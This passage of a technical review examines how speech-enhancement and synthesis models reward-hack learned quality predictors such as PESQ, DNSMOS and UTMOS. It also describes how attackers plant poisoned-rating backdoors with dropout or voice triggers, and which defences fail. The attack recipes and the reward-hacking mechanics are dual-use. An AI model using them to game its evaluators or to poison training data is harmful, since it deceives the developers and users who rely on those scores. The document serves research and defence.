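This flaw is easy to repair. De Oliveira and colleagues based the level on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which a single huge value can't shift. In the differentiable version of PESQ, this almost eliminated the benefit of the click, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with standard PESQ. But this change did not fix the flaw behind the high-pitched artefacts, and training can still exploit other flaws that nobody has thought to repair.

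They also adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, without a network. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and the resulting audio contained distortion and amplified noise. So an optimiser can exploit PESQ, as it can learned predictors, in much the same way whether it changes the signal or a generator's weights.

### Milder use of PESQ in training

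Few developers train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to an objective that also keeps the output close to the clean original. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested whether this makes it safe. They compared three versions of one enhancement model that differed in the weight on PESQ:

| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
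| None | 2.91 | 19.43 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 13.21 |
| High | 3.73 | 7.70 |

Twelve audio experts compared the versions in pairs, using these recordings and others from a less familiar dataset. They preferred the version with no PESQ term overall. Based on a ranking model fitted to their choices, they would prefer it to the medium version about 59% of the time and to the high version about 85% of the time.

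De Oliveira and colleagues trained a second model with and without a MetricGAN-type term. The term raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on the familiar test set but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on the unfamiliar one, and listeners preferred the model without it (p = 0.03). The discriminator had learned from a small dataset and was inaccurate on other data. On the unfamiliar recordings, it scored the enhanced speech at about 1.8 when the true PESQ was about 2.2. Retraining with the true metric corrects the discriminator only on the kinds of recordings used in training.

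These preferences reverse those in the two 2019 experiments, where listeners favoured the systems trained on PESQ. Different starting points may explain this. The Quality-Net experiment began with a system that scored about 2.5 on PESQ, and its output still contained audible noise that the new objective could remove. The second model in the 2026 study reached 3.35 without any PESQ term, so a larger share of any further gain may come from exploiting flaws in PESQ.

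Other published scores can fail to show that a generator is exploiting PESQ. The original MetricGAN experiment also reported three composite measures, all calculated partly from PESQ. In the 2026 data, PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance, so a generator that exploits PESQ will usually raise them as well. Good results on these measures are therefore weak evidence that training on PESQ carried over to other metrics, which is how Fu and colleagues interpreted them.

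## Reinforcement learning with predicted quality as the reward

Reinforcement learning can train a speech generator using only a quality predictor's scores, whereas training through the predictor's gradients requires access to its weights. The generator produces several versions of the same utterance, the predictor scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring versions more likely. Developers can therefore use a predictor that runs as an online service, or a reward with no usable gradient, such as the number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong.

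### How selection finds flaws

GRPO, which Alavi and Williamson used to train their codec attackers, is also common when predicted quality is the reward. It reinforces any output that scores above its group's average, even if the high score comes from a flaw in the predictor.

Suppose a generator makes ten versions of one recording, and their true quality and the predictor's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 MOS. The top-scoring version will, on average, score about 0.22 above their mean, but only half of that lead comes from better speech, and the rest comes from predictor error.

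Random errors in the predictor's scores do little lasting harm because, over thousands of recordings, they don't push the generator in any consistent direction. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the generator can learn from them. If a predictor slightly overrates speech with unnaturally silent pauses, versions with such pauses will score higher than others in their group a little more often, and the generator will learn to produce them. Once the generator runs out of real improvements, these errors account for more of the difference between its versions' scores.

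Predictors are also poor at this kind of comparison. *MOS-RMBench*, a benchmark from *From Scores to Preferences* (2025), measures how often a model picks the better of two recordings. Most models did considerably worse on synthetic speech than on human speech, and all of them struggled when the two recordings had very similar MOS. Both problems apply to ten outputs from one generator for the same input, since all are synthetic and many will differ only slightly.

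Preference training is a simpler alternative. Developers generate the versions before training begins and use the predictor to sort them into pairs, each with a winner w and a loser l. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability that the generator currently gives to a version, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point. With a fixed set of pairs, the predictor never scores the altered generator's output, so training can't use new scores to pursue a flaw step by step, as online reinforcement learning can. It can still amplify any flaw that helped the original winners.

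### DNSMOS as the only reward

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSE-GRPO*, applied GRPO to an enhancement network that turns random noise into a mel spectrogram of clean speech in ten steps, guided by the noisy recording. HiFi-GAN then converts the spectrogram to audio. In each round, they generated ten enhanced versions of each of 72 noisy recordings, then updated the network four times. The ten steps are normally deterministic, so the researchers added fresh noise at two of the early steps to make the versions differ.

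With DNSMOS as the only reward, the average score on test recordings without reverberation rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 updates. DNSMOS would have scored about 270,000 candidates by then, at 720 per round. No earlier system in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored above 3.48. They call the increase implausible and treat it as reward hacking.

Their evidence for reward hacking is weak, however. They also found that training on either of two other measures alone lowered DNSMOS, which shows that the measures conflict but not which one is right. They say that training on a single reward often harms the audio, but they ran no listening test, and the only scores they published for the version trained on DNSMOS were DNSMOS scores.

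Alavi and Williamson measured more of the side effects in a similar experiment. They trained a small enhancement network in the ordinary way, then ran GRPO for 2,500 steps with SSL-MOS as the reward. They left out the usual penalty for diverging from the original network, so only the predictor constrained training. Averaged over three runs, the predicted score rose by 0.26, while PESQ fell by 0.23, ESTOI by 0.06 and SI-SDR by 6.1 dB. The drop in PESQ varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, but the drop in SI-SDR was more consistent.

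*The limits of reference-free speech quality metrics...* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied speech synthesis. According to Alavi and Williamson's summary, the optimised score rose while scores from an independent panel fell. The same pattern thus appears when the generator starts from text instead of a noisy recording. Listeners confirmed similar damage from a different reward in *RRPO* (2025), where a baseline trained on a learned reward for emotional speech did well on emotion but fell substantially below its starting model on naturalness.

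### A weighted sum of three rewards

To prevent hacking, Wang and colleagues combined DNSMOS with speaker similarity, which compares the voice with that of the clean original, and SpeechBERTScore, which compares the content. The reward is

0.6 × DNSMOS / s₁ + speaker similarity / s₂ + SpeechBERTScore / s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the measures' standard deviations on a sample of collected data.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because GRPO responds to differences within a group. Suppose DNSMOS has a standard deviation of 0.15 across versions and speaker similarity has one of 0.02, and the two vary independently. Their unscaled sum would correlate at 0.99 with DNSMOS but only 0.13 with similarity, so similarity would have almost no effect on training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in text generation, where models trained with GRPO on two rewards mainly optimized the one that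 varied more.

Wang and colleagues found the weight of 0.6 by trial and error. A larger weight made training focus too much on DNSMOS, and a smaller one left DNSMOS under-optimised. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar mixture for text-to-speech, combining speaker similarity, a speech recogniser's accuracy and DNSMOS.

After 5,000 updates on the combined reward, FlowSE-GRPO's scores had changed as follows:

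| Test recordings | DNSMOS | Speaker similarity (%) | SpeechBERTScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reverberation | 3.373 → 3.549 | 88.88 → 90.43 | 86.35 → 86.72 |
| With reverberation | 3.254 → 3.530 | 73.72 → 77.75 | 73.62 → 75.89 |
| Real recordings | 3.115 → 3.356 | no clean original | no clean original |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination alleviates reward hacking. But DNSMOS still rose to 3.549 on the recordings without reverberation, which is about four fifths of the gain they had called implausible. The 3.549 score therefore also needs some explanation if 3.59 is implausibly high.

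The other two measures rose, which is mildly reassuring because both compare the output with the clean original, and it would be hard for a generator to raise them with sounds unrelated to the speech. But they were also part of the reward. The only other scores in the evaluation were DNSMOS's separate ratings of speech and background, which come from the same network. The real recordings were scored only with DNSMOS.

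The DNSMOS-only result comes from a run with a noise level of 0.2, while the combined-reward run used 0.4 and lasted more than three times as long. Wang and colleagues warn that more noise speeds up learning but may encourage reward hacking. The small difference between 3.59 and 3.549 may therefore not be due to the combined reward alone.

### What listeners preferred

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, played their results to people. They worked with two enhancers, UniSE and GenSE, that generate clean speech as a sequence of codec tokens, much as a language model generates text. Their training rule, GSPO, is a variant of GRPO that treats each sequence as a whole. It compared four versions of each noisy clip, using the reward

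DNSMOS + UTMOS + (1 − word error rate)

where the word error rate comes from the speech recogniser Whisper. They also trained UniSE on each of the three parts alone. In the listening test, 21 participants heard a degraded recording and two enhanced versions of it, and had to choose one.

| Reward used to train UniSE | Elo rating | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1571 | 71.4% |
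| Word error rate only | 1541 | 40.0% |
| UTMOS only | 1494 | 51.7% |
| None (starting model) | 1476 | – |
| DNSMOS only | 1335 | 33.3% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarises every pairing. The combined reward's lead of 95 points over the starting model corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. (The paper's text gives slightly different percentages from its table for two of the pairings: 37% for DNSMOS and 55% for UTMOS.)

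The version trained on DNSMOS alone came last and lost every comparison with the combined and UTMOS-only versions. This ranking is much better evidence of reward hacking than an implausible score, because the versions started from the same model and people judged their output.

The test was small, though. If each participant made ten choices, there were 210 across ten pairings, and they weren't evenly spread. A result of 52.5% requires at least 40 choices, 61.0% at least 41 and 51.7% at least 29. That leaves at most 100 for the other seven pairings, or about 14 each. With 15 choices, chance would produce a split of 10 to 5 or wider about 30% of the time. The DNSMOS-only version's 33.3% against the starting model is therefore weak evidence on its own, although its overall rating supports the same conclusion.

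The small numbers may also explain why the version trained on word errors lost to the starting model in 60% of their comparisons but finished well above it in the table's overall ranking.

The evidence for combining rewards is weaker than the evidence against using DNSMOS alone. Listeners chose the combined version over the one trained on word errors 52.5% of the time, which is close to an even split. Much of the benefit could come from the word error rate, which isn't a quality predictor. Training a version on DNSMOS and UTMOS together, without the recogniser, would have shown whether using two predictors limits how far the model can exploit either one.

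Listeners also heard only UniSE, whose scores changed the least. The combined reward raised its overall DNSMOS score by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the test set. GenSE's score on real recordings rose by 0.62, from 2.60 to 3.22. On a personalised version of DNSMOS, GenSE's score for speakerphone recordings rose from 2.96 to 4.36. Berdoz and colleagues cite the personalised scores as evidence that the training generalises beyond its reward, but a variant of DNSMOS may well share the original's flaws. Some of GenSE's gain is probably real, because it had more room to improve, but nobody has reported whether listeners would also rate its speakerphone results 1.4 points higher.

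### Training on UTMOS alone

Some developers use UTMOS as the only measure of quality in training. GSEPF, an enhancement method that Berdoz and colleagues describe, uses UTMOS instead of human preferences to construct fixed pairs, then trains on them with DPO. In speech synthesis, *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses UTMOS as the reward for WaveGrad 2R, which generates audio by gradually removing noise. The generator gets a reward only at the last step, when UTMOS scores the finished audio. Despite the paper's title, the feedback comes from a network trained on human ratings, not from people who heard the new audio.

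Fixed pairs show which version scored higher, but not by how much. Unless the developer filters out pairs with close scores, a version that scores 3.91 against 3.90 counts the same as one that scores 4.5 against 3.0. Small errors in UTMOS's scores can change the winner in many of these close pairs, and consistent errors bias the results in the same direction each time.

Berdoz and colleagues' UTMOS-only version gives some idea of how listeners judge such training, although it used online reinforcement learning. Listeners were about evenly split between this version and the starting model. Training with UTMOS did not cause the damage that training with DNSMOS did, but it showed no clear benefit either.

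Berdoz and colleagues suggest that a model can inflate DNSMOS superficially by suppressing noise, whereas UTMOS is harder to exploit because it was trained on human ratings. But DNSMOS was also trained on human ratings, so the kind of speech rated may matter more. UTMOS was trained on ratings of synthetic voices, which resemble the output of a token-based generator more than the output of older noise suppressors does. The result also partly fits the attack benchmark, in which attackers hacked UTMOS less often than DNSMOS, although they raised the UTMOS score slightly more on average. Neither result rules out speech getting worse while UTMOS stays high, as in Huang and Toda's attacks.

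### Pairs on which every metric agrees

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one measure outweigh a loss on another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*. Their dataset, GenSR-Pref, contains about 80,000 pairs of restored recordings, and they keep a pair only if the preferred recording scores higher on all four measures used, which are NISQA, DNSMOS, SpeechBERTScore and speaker similarity.

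Keeping only the pairs on which all measures agree improves accuracy greatly when the measures make different mistakes. Suppose each of four measures picks the better recording 70% of the time, independently of the others. All four are right on 24% of pairs (0.7⁴) and all four are wrong on 0.8% (0.3⁴). After the other pairs are discarded, 97% of those left have the right winner. But if all four measures always make the same mistakes, no pairs are discarded and accuracy stays at 70%. Real measures fall between these extremes.

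Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of generator with DPO and compared the agreed pairs with pairs chosen by one measure at a time. These are the results for Flow-SR, a generator similar in design to the one in FlowSE-GRPO:

| How they chose the winner | DNSMOS | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.104 | 4.010 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
| All measures agree | 3.230 | 4.672 | 0.830 | 0.924 |
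| DNSMOS only | 3.179 | 4.206 | 0.815 | 0.918 |
| NISQA only | 3.147 | 4.495 | 0.814 | 0.920 |
| SpeechBERTScore only | 3.129 | 4.209 | 0.826 | 0.919 |
| Speaker similarity only | 3.091 | 4.095 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

The agreed pairs gave the best result in every column, and even raised the NISQA score more than the pairs chosen using NISQA did. Protection against hacking can't explain that, because a generator that exploited NISQA should have had the highest NISQA score. Agreement probably also removes pairs with a doubtful winner, which makes the training data cleaner.

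The versions trained on one measure show little sign of hacking in this table, since their scores on the other measures barely fell. The trade-off was clearer in another generator, AnyEnhance, where training on NISQA alone lowered SpeechBERTScore from 0.829 to 0.811. Overall, the comparison is stronger evidence that agreed pairs are good training data than that they prevent hacking.

As with FlowSE-GRPO, the measures used to evaluate the result had also been used in training. Zhang and colleagues also ran listening tests, with ten raters per pair of recordings. Most raters were speech researchers. They chose the newly trained versions in up to 54.5% of comparisons on audiobook speech. For singing, the new versions of the three generators won 30.3%, 48.5% and 33.3% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues count these as improvements, so many of the judgments must have been ties. The raters compared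 each generator only with its own earlier version, not with versions trained on a single measure, so the tests support the training as a whole but can't show that agreement between measures made it safer.

One result suggests that the veto didn't fully prevent training from raising NISQA scores at the expense of other measures. On noisy recordings without reverberation, AnyEnhance's average NISQA score rose from 4.82 to 5.01, above the top of the rating scale, while SpeechBERTScore fell slightly, from 0.907 to 0.904, and speaker similarity fell from 0.988 to 0.987. Training on pairs whose winner is better on every measure doesn't guarantee that the generator will improve on every measure.

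Developers can avoid predictors by always making the clean original the winner, but when Zhang and colleagues tried this, the generator collapsed. The DPO loss depends on the gap between winner and loser, and the generator could widen that gap by drastically lowering the probability of everything except the clean recording. Pairs of the generator's own outputs worked better, so developers still need a way to choose between them.

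### When the metrics share a flaw

Suppose an artefact raises DNSMOS by 0.3 and lowers UTMOS by 0.4. A reward that sums the two scores falls, which discourages the artefact. If UTMOS falls by only 0.1, the sum rises by 0.2 and the generator learns the artefact, although a rule that requires both scores to agree would reject the pair. If both scores rise, neither method prevents the generator from learning the artefact.

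Such shared errors do occur. When Alavi and Williamson trained their enhancement network on SSL-MOS alone, its NISQA score rose by 0.34 and its UTMOS score by 0.02, even though PESQ, ESTOI and SI-SDR all fell. Speaker similarity and word errors barely changed, and DNSMOS fell by less than 0.08. Adding NISQA, UTMOS, speaker similarity, word errors or DNSMOS to the reward would have penalized the change little or not at all.

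Adding more predicted scores to the reward doesn't help much if they come from the same network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Speech Enhancement with Multi-Metric Supervision from Learned Quality Assessment*, built one network that predicts 22 measures, including PESQ, DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS. They trained it on more than 500,000 enhanced recordings and then used its gradients to train enhancers. On real recordings with no clean original, the enhancers learned to produce audio that scored highly without sounding better. The 22 predictions share most of the network, so one weakness can raise many of them together. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the output's spectrogram close to the original enhancer's. This restricts how far the output can change but doesn't fix the predictor, and it presumably limits real improvements too.

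A combined reward therefore has to be checked against a measure that is not part of it. This measure has to be of a different kind from those in the reward. For the enhancer trained on SSL-MOS, NISQA would have shown an improvement where PESQ showed damage. Developers also have to avoid optimising the outside measure. A developer who tries four sets of weights and keeps the one with the best held-out score has started to optimise that score, though far less intensely than training does.

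Computed measures can't settle every disagreement, because inaudible changes also lower PESQ and SI-SDR. A listening test can if it includes the starting model, the version trained on a single reward and the version trained on combined rewards, as the test by Berdoz and colleagues did.

*P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) examined results from the URGENT competition and concluded that listeners' ratings, DNSMOS and NISQA do not reliably detect hallucinations on their own when an enhancer generates speech afresh. A listener who hears only the enhanced recording may give a clear, natural sentence a 5 without knowing that the speaker said something else. The paper recommends adding a measure of phone fidelity, which checks whether the output contains the right speech sounds.

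## Predictors trained on poisoned ratings

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker creates in a predictor by adding altered recordings with false ratings to its training data. The predictors discussed so far learned from honest ratings, and their flaws were accidents that an attacker or a generator later found. A predictor trained on the altered recordings learns to give a certain score whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, is present. It scores other recordings much like a predictor trained on honest ratings.

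### Triggers that occur on their own

Many backdoors in speech systems respond to an added sound, such as a beep, which the attacker must get into the recording. This is difficult with a quality predictor because its owner usually chooses what to score. For example, a conferencing company scores its own customers' calls, and a rival cannot add beeps to them. In *EventTrojan*, Ren and colleagues therefore chose triggers that occur in normal use.

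In Alavi and Williamson's meeting scenario, the trigger is a dropout, a gap of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds left by missing packets of data. Internet calls usually carry about 20 milliseconds of speech per packet, so this means losing 10 to 25 packets in a row. The attacker cuts such gaps into some training recordings and labels those recordings 5, the top score. A company that trains its predictor on this data will get top scores for calls with dropouts, so it won't add bandwidth when its customers need it.

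The other scenario is a voice conversion challenge, where entrants compete to make one person's speech sound like another's. The target speakers are public, so an attacker can convert some training recordings to a target's voice and label them 5. Entrants who check their systems with the poisoned predictor then see excellent scores whatever the quality. *BadSQA* (2023), the first version of the same paper, presents this as a way to beat rivals. It could only work by misleading them about their progress, because if the organisers ranked entries with the same predictor, everyone would score close to 5.

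### Results with 3% of the data altered

Ren and colleagues trained NISQA and SSL-MOS models on four datasets, two for each scenario, with 3% of the training data altered. The triggered recordings scored within 0.5 MOS of the attacker's target 97% to 100% of the time. The first version used slightly different triggers and one different dataset, and its results were similar:

| Training data | Trigger | Predictor | Correlation with listeners, honest → poisoned | Success rate |
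|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSTN (phone calls) | dropout | NISQA | 0.82 → 0.81 | 99.5% |
| PSTN | dropout | SSL-MOS | 0.83 → 0.83 | 99.9% |
| Tencent (meetings) | dropout | NISQA | 0.96 → 0.95 | 93.9% |
| Tencent | dropout | SSL-MOS | 0.97 → 0.97 | 94.5% |
| VCC 2018 (voice conversion) | target voice | NISQA | 0.67 → 0.66 | 99.99% |
| VCC 2018 | target voice | SSL-MOS | 0.72 → 0.72 | 99.97% |
| BVCC (synthetic voices) | target voice | NISQA | 0.78 → 0.77 | 99.7% |
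| BVCC | target voice | SSL-MOS | 0.87 → 0.87 | 99.8% |

The correlations are for recordings without the trigger, and none fell by more than 0.01.

An attacker doesn't need to alter many recordings. For the Tencent data, 3% of the training portion is about 180. At 1%, or about 60, the attack on this dataset mostly failed, and so did a comparison attack that used a beep. *BadSQA* attributes this to the small number of altered recordings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BVCC is smaller still and the paper reports no such failure there.

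The dropout results are easy to interpret because models trained on unpoisoned ratings never scored a recording with a dropout within half a point of 5. The results for converted speech are less clear because it can sound good. In three of the four cases, unpoisoned models already scored 25%, 16% and 18% of the converted recordings within half a point of 5, so some of the attack's "successes" could have been correct scores. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a target score of 1. The average success rate stayed above 99%, which is hard to explain by anything except the backdoor.

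### Why ordinary validation misses it

Developers usually test a new predictor by comparing its scores with human ratings on recordings kept out of training. If those recordings don't contain the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the result. But if the developer sets aside part of the poisoned dataset for testing, about 3% of the test recordings will have both the trigger and the false rating. On these recordings, the test will count the poisoned predictor's scores as correct and penalize a predictor without the backdoor.

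Poisoning can also produce extra top scores without lowering the correlation. The honestly trained SSL-MOS model scored 0.02% of ordinary phone recordings within half a point of 5, and the poisoned one scored 3.91% in that range, but the correlation was 0.83 for both. Real dropouts in the calls probably don't explain the increase, because the beep backdoor caused a similar one, from 0.03% to 4.55%. A developer could notice the increase only by knowing how many top scores to expect. Even then, the count isn't generally a reliable sign of poisoning, because the share of top scores on VCC 2018 differed by seven percentage points between two honestly trained SSL-MOS models.

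### Measuring success without a threshold

These success rates depend on the cut-off of 0.5 MOS. If the target is 5, a predictor that scores every triggered recording 4.55 has a success rate of 100%, while one that scores them all 4.45 has a success rate of 0%.

Ren and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the area under a curve that shows how the success rate grows as the permitted error increases. If the permitted error runs from 0 to 4, the full width of the MOS scale, and the area is rescaled to a maximum of 1, then

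area = 1 − (average distance from the target) / 4

The two predictors in the example would get 0.89 and 0.86, which reflects how similar they are.

The disadvantage of using the area is that an attack that does nothing still gets a score. An unpoisoned predictor that rates damaged calls at 2 is three points from a target of 5, so its area is 0.25. One that rates good converted speech at 4 has an area of 0.75. A poisoned predictor's area therefore means little unless the unpoisoned predictor's area is reported with it.

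### Different voice converters

The attacker has to choose a voice converter for the training recordings without knowing which ones the other entrants will use. *BadSQA* tested this with three converters, planting the backdoor with one and triggering it with another. On VCC 2018, the average success rate was 91.7% for NISQA and 87.6% for SSL-MOS. On BVCC, both rates were more than a quarter lower, which the paper suggests may be because that dataset combines recordings from many sources.

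The drop may mean that the predictors relied partly on traces that a particular converter leaves in the sound. If they had learned only to recognise the target's voice, the choice of converter should have mattered little, provided that each one imitated the voice well. In a further test on VCC 2018, the researchers picked a target speaker at random for each altered recording, and the backdoor still transferred between converters 82.9% of the time for NISQA and 96.9% for SSL-MOS, so the trigger doesn't have to be a single voice. *BadSQA* concludes that the backdoor transfers much better in SSL-MOS, but this holds only for the random-speaker test.

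### Trying to remove the backdoor

Ren and colleagues tried two general-purpose remedies. One was pruning, which removes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. After they pruned 20% of the network, the attack still succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered recordings. Pruning mainly reduced NISQA's ordinary accuracy. On the Tencent data, its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.84 after pruning, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned poisoned model in the first version of the paper.

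Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, offer a possible reason why pruning a few neurons has little effect on the backdoor. They studied networks that estimate where a person is looking or how the head is turned, which, like speech quality predictors, output continuous values. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few neurons can decide the result by raising one class's score above the others. A network with a continuous output adds up contributions from all the neurons in its last hidden layer, so the backdoor can be spread across them.

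The other remedy, fine-tuning, continues training the predictor on new data. Ren and colleagues found that the backdoor largely survived except on the Tencent data, where the success rate fell to 55% and the area to 0.74. They call this still acceptable for an attacker, but it is also a substantial improvement for the defender, since nearly half of the triggered recordings no longer scored close to the target. The backdoor had already been weakest on the Tencent data in the first version.

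Fine-tuning has worked better on some other models. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned a gaze estimator on trusted images amounting to 10% of the dataset, its average error on triggered images fell from 15.9 to 4.3 degrees. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech recognisers using one person's natural voice as the trigger, and fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. But in *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*, Yu, Xia and colleagues found that their backdoor in image quality predictors withstood both fine-tuning and pruning. Fine-tuning is probably worth trying on a suspect predictor, but nobody should assume it worked without testing for the trigger.

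### Detecting poisoned ratings

The false ratings may be the easiest part of the attack to catch. A MOS of exactly 5 requires every listener to give the top rating, which is rare for phone calls, so hundreds of recordings labelled 5 should stand out. Anyone who played a few would hear the dropouts. The poisoning would be harder to spot if the recordings contained converted speech that sounds good, or if the attacker chose a less extreme rating, such as 4.3.

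A developer can also check ratings automatically by testing whether similar recordings have similar ratings. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show that the accuracy of such a check depends heavily on how similarity is measured. They worked with small photographs, 3% of which had false labels, and compared each label with those of the most similar images. When they measured similarity with a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check was barely better than chance for one pair of classes (an AUROC of 0.546, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because the network had already learned to treat the false labels as correct. With a network that had never seen any of the labels, the AUROC was 0.967.

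For speech, the independent network could be wav2vec 2.0, provided it has not been trained on the ratings. This might not work, because a gap of a third of a second may hardly change features averaged over ten seconds. Dey and Islam also found that one method can detect false labels better than another and still leave a more dangerous model after retraining, so the developer would need to retrain the predictor and test it again.

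Inspecting labels cannot reveal an attack that leaves them correct. Yu and colleagues built such an attack on image quality predictors by altering 20% of the training images and keeping the original ratings. On the larger of their two datasets, it moved one predictor's score on average 29% as far as intended, compared with 65% when they also falsified the ratings. There appears to be no published attack of this kind on speech quality predictors.

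### Detecting a poisoned predictor

Someone who downloads a finished predictor may never see its training data. Du and colleagues developed DRMGuard to test for backdoors in this situation. It searches for a small change that makes the network give nearly the same output for every input, and reports a backdoor if that change is unusually small. The test needs a small set of trusted examples. Its accuracy ranged from 70% to 100% across four image datasets.

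The method may not carry over well to speech quality. It relies on honestly trained networks being hard to push towards a single output, but tiny waveform changes can move the scores of honestly trained speech quality predictors by a point or more, so it could raise many false alarms. Event triggers such as dropouts add another difficulty because they also occur in ordinary phone calls. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, warns that methods which reconstruct the trigger can struggle when it looks like ordinary data.

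Another approach examines each recording as it arrives. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distorts a recording in various ways and counts how often the network's answer changes. A trigger can make the answer unusually stable when another voice is mixed in, or unusually likely to change when the acoustics are altered. The method separated triggered from clean recordings with an average AUROC of 0.979 across seven attacks on a speaker recogniser. It records only whether the answer changes, so a version for MOS predictors would need to track how far the score moves. Wang and colleagues describe backdoor defences for audio as still at an early stage, and no published detector seems to be designed for speech quality predictors.

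A user who suspects a particular trigger, such as a gap in the audio, can test for it by adding it to several good recordings and checking that their scores fall. This takes little work, but it finds only the triggers someone thinks to try.

### How realistic the attack is

The researchers trained all the poisoned predictors themselves. They found no backdoor in any released version of NISQA or SSL-MOS, and their results give no reason to suspect one.

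A real attacker would have to supply data that the victim trusts. Collecting ratings is expensive, so developers reuse other people's datasets, but most of these come from known research groups and competition organisers. The attacker would need to work for one of them, tamper with a copy, or publish a dataset useful enough for others to adopt. Mixing sources also makes poisoned recordings a smaller share of the training data. If one of eight equally large datasets had 3% of its recordings altered, they would make up less than 0.4% of the total, well below the 1% that was too little on the Tencent data.

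The dropout scenario also depends on real gaps resembling the artificial ones. The test recordings in *BadSQA* had stretches of complete digital silence. *BadSQA* shows a similar silent gap in a captured Tencent Meeting call, but many calling programs fill gaps with noise or repeated sound, which might not trigger the backdoor.

Releasing a poisoned predictor would be simpler than getting false ratings into someone else's training data, because the attacker could control all of the training. The flaw might also spread to new predictors. *ProxyMOS* (2026) combines public predictors' scores to label large collections of unrated speech, then trains a new predictor on those labels. If one of the public predictors gave top scores to speech with dropouts, the new one could learn some of that error, although the other predictors' scores would weaken it.

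## Whether an exploit works on other predictors

An exploit transfers if audio built to fool one predictor also fools another. Someone who suspects a system has learned to exploit UTMOS can also score its output with DNSMOS, but this check won't detect the exploit if it raises both scores. The organisers of the REAL-TSE Challenge relied on a similar check when they ranked entries by the older DNSMOS, which entrants did not appear to have targeted.

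If an exploit transfers, an attacker can also use it against a service whose weights are secret, by using a public network's gradients to alter a recording and then submitting that recording to the service. Transfer matters less in many competitions. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024) point out in *IOI* that video-processing benchmarks usually publish their metrics, so a cheating entrant can attack the metric directly.

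### Recordings, predictors and methods

An exploit can work on other recordings, other predictors, or both. The loud click that raises PESQ works on almost any recording, but it relies on two steps in PESQ's calculation, so there is no reason to expect it to raise other scores. PGD fits a perturbation to one recording, sample by sample, so the perturbation would probably do little when added to a different one, but it may raise several predictors' scores for the recording it was made for.

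A predictor that resists one attack method may still be vulnerable to another. Alavi and Williamson's retrained versions of SSL-MOS usually withstood a codec attack better than the original, but PGD on the waveform still succeeded on nearly every recording.

### How much two predictors must have in common

The first-order formula for waveform attacks also shows what transfer requires. Write gᵢ for the attacked predictor's gradient at sample i and hᵢ for a second predictor's gradient there. The attacker moves each sample by e in the direction of gᵢ, so the second score changes by about

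e × (h₁ × sign(g₁) + h₂ × sign(g₂) + … + hₙ × sign(gₙ))

If every hᵢ has the same size and the two gradients agree in sign at a share p of the samples, this comes to

(2p − 1) × the largest change that an attack of this size could cause in the second score

If an attack aimed directly at the second predictor would raise its score by one point, a transferred attack with unrelated gradients (p of about 50%) typically changes that score by 0.005 points in either direction for a three-second clip. At 55% agreement the transferred attack raises the score by 0.1 points, and at 60% by 0.2. An exploit can therefore partly transfer even when the best direction differs between the two predictors for almost half the samples.

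### Attacks on SSL-MOS, scored by other predictors

Alavi and Williamson scored some of their attacks on SSL-MOS with predictors the attacks had not targeted. PGD on the waveform raised UTMOS by 0.802 points, although it moved no sample by more than 0.002. A codec attack counted as successful only if it raised SSL-MOS by more than 0.3, but the successful ones barely affected the other predictors, changing UTMOS by −0.004 and DNSMOS by −0.048.

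The waveform attack seems to exploit a weakness that both predictors share. The rise of 0.8 is unlikely to come from a real improvement in the speech, because the perturbation is too small to remove noise or repair a synthetic voice, and random noise lowers UTMOS scores.

The codec hacks are weaker than PGD, but that probably isn't the only reason they had no visible effect on UTMOS. If PGD had raised SSL-MOS by four points, the full width of the scale, the UTMOS gain would have been a fifth of that. At the same rate, a codec hack that raised SSL-MOS by 0.3 would have raised UTMOS by 0.06, but the measured change was about zero. The kind of change probably matters as well, since the codec attacker applies a single shift of 128 numbers throughout the recording, whereas PGD adjusts every sample separately.

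SSL-MOS and UTMOS both start from wav2vec 2.0 and were both trained on the BVCC ratings. A weakness in the pretrained network, or a bias that both learned from those ratings, could explain why the waveform attack transferred. Testing this hypothesis would require versions of SSL-MOS that change only the pretrained network and others that change only the training ratings. A simpler first step would be to score the PGD recordings with DNSMOS, which shares neither the network nor the ratings. Alavi and Williamson report DNSMOS results only for the codec attack.

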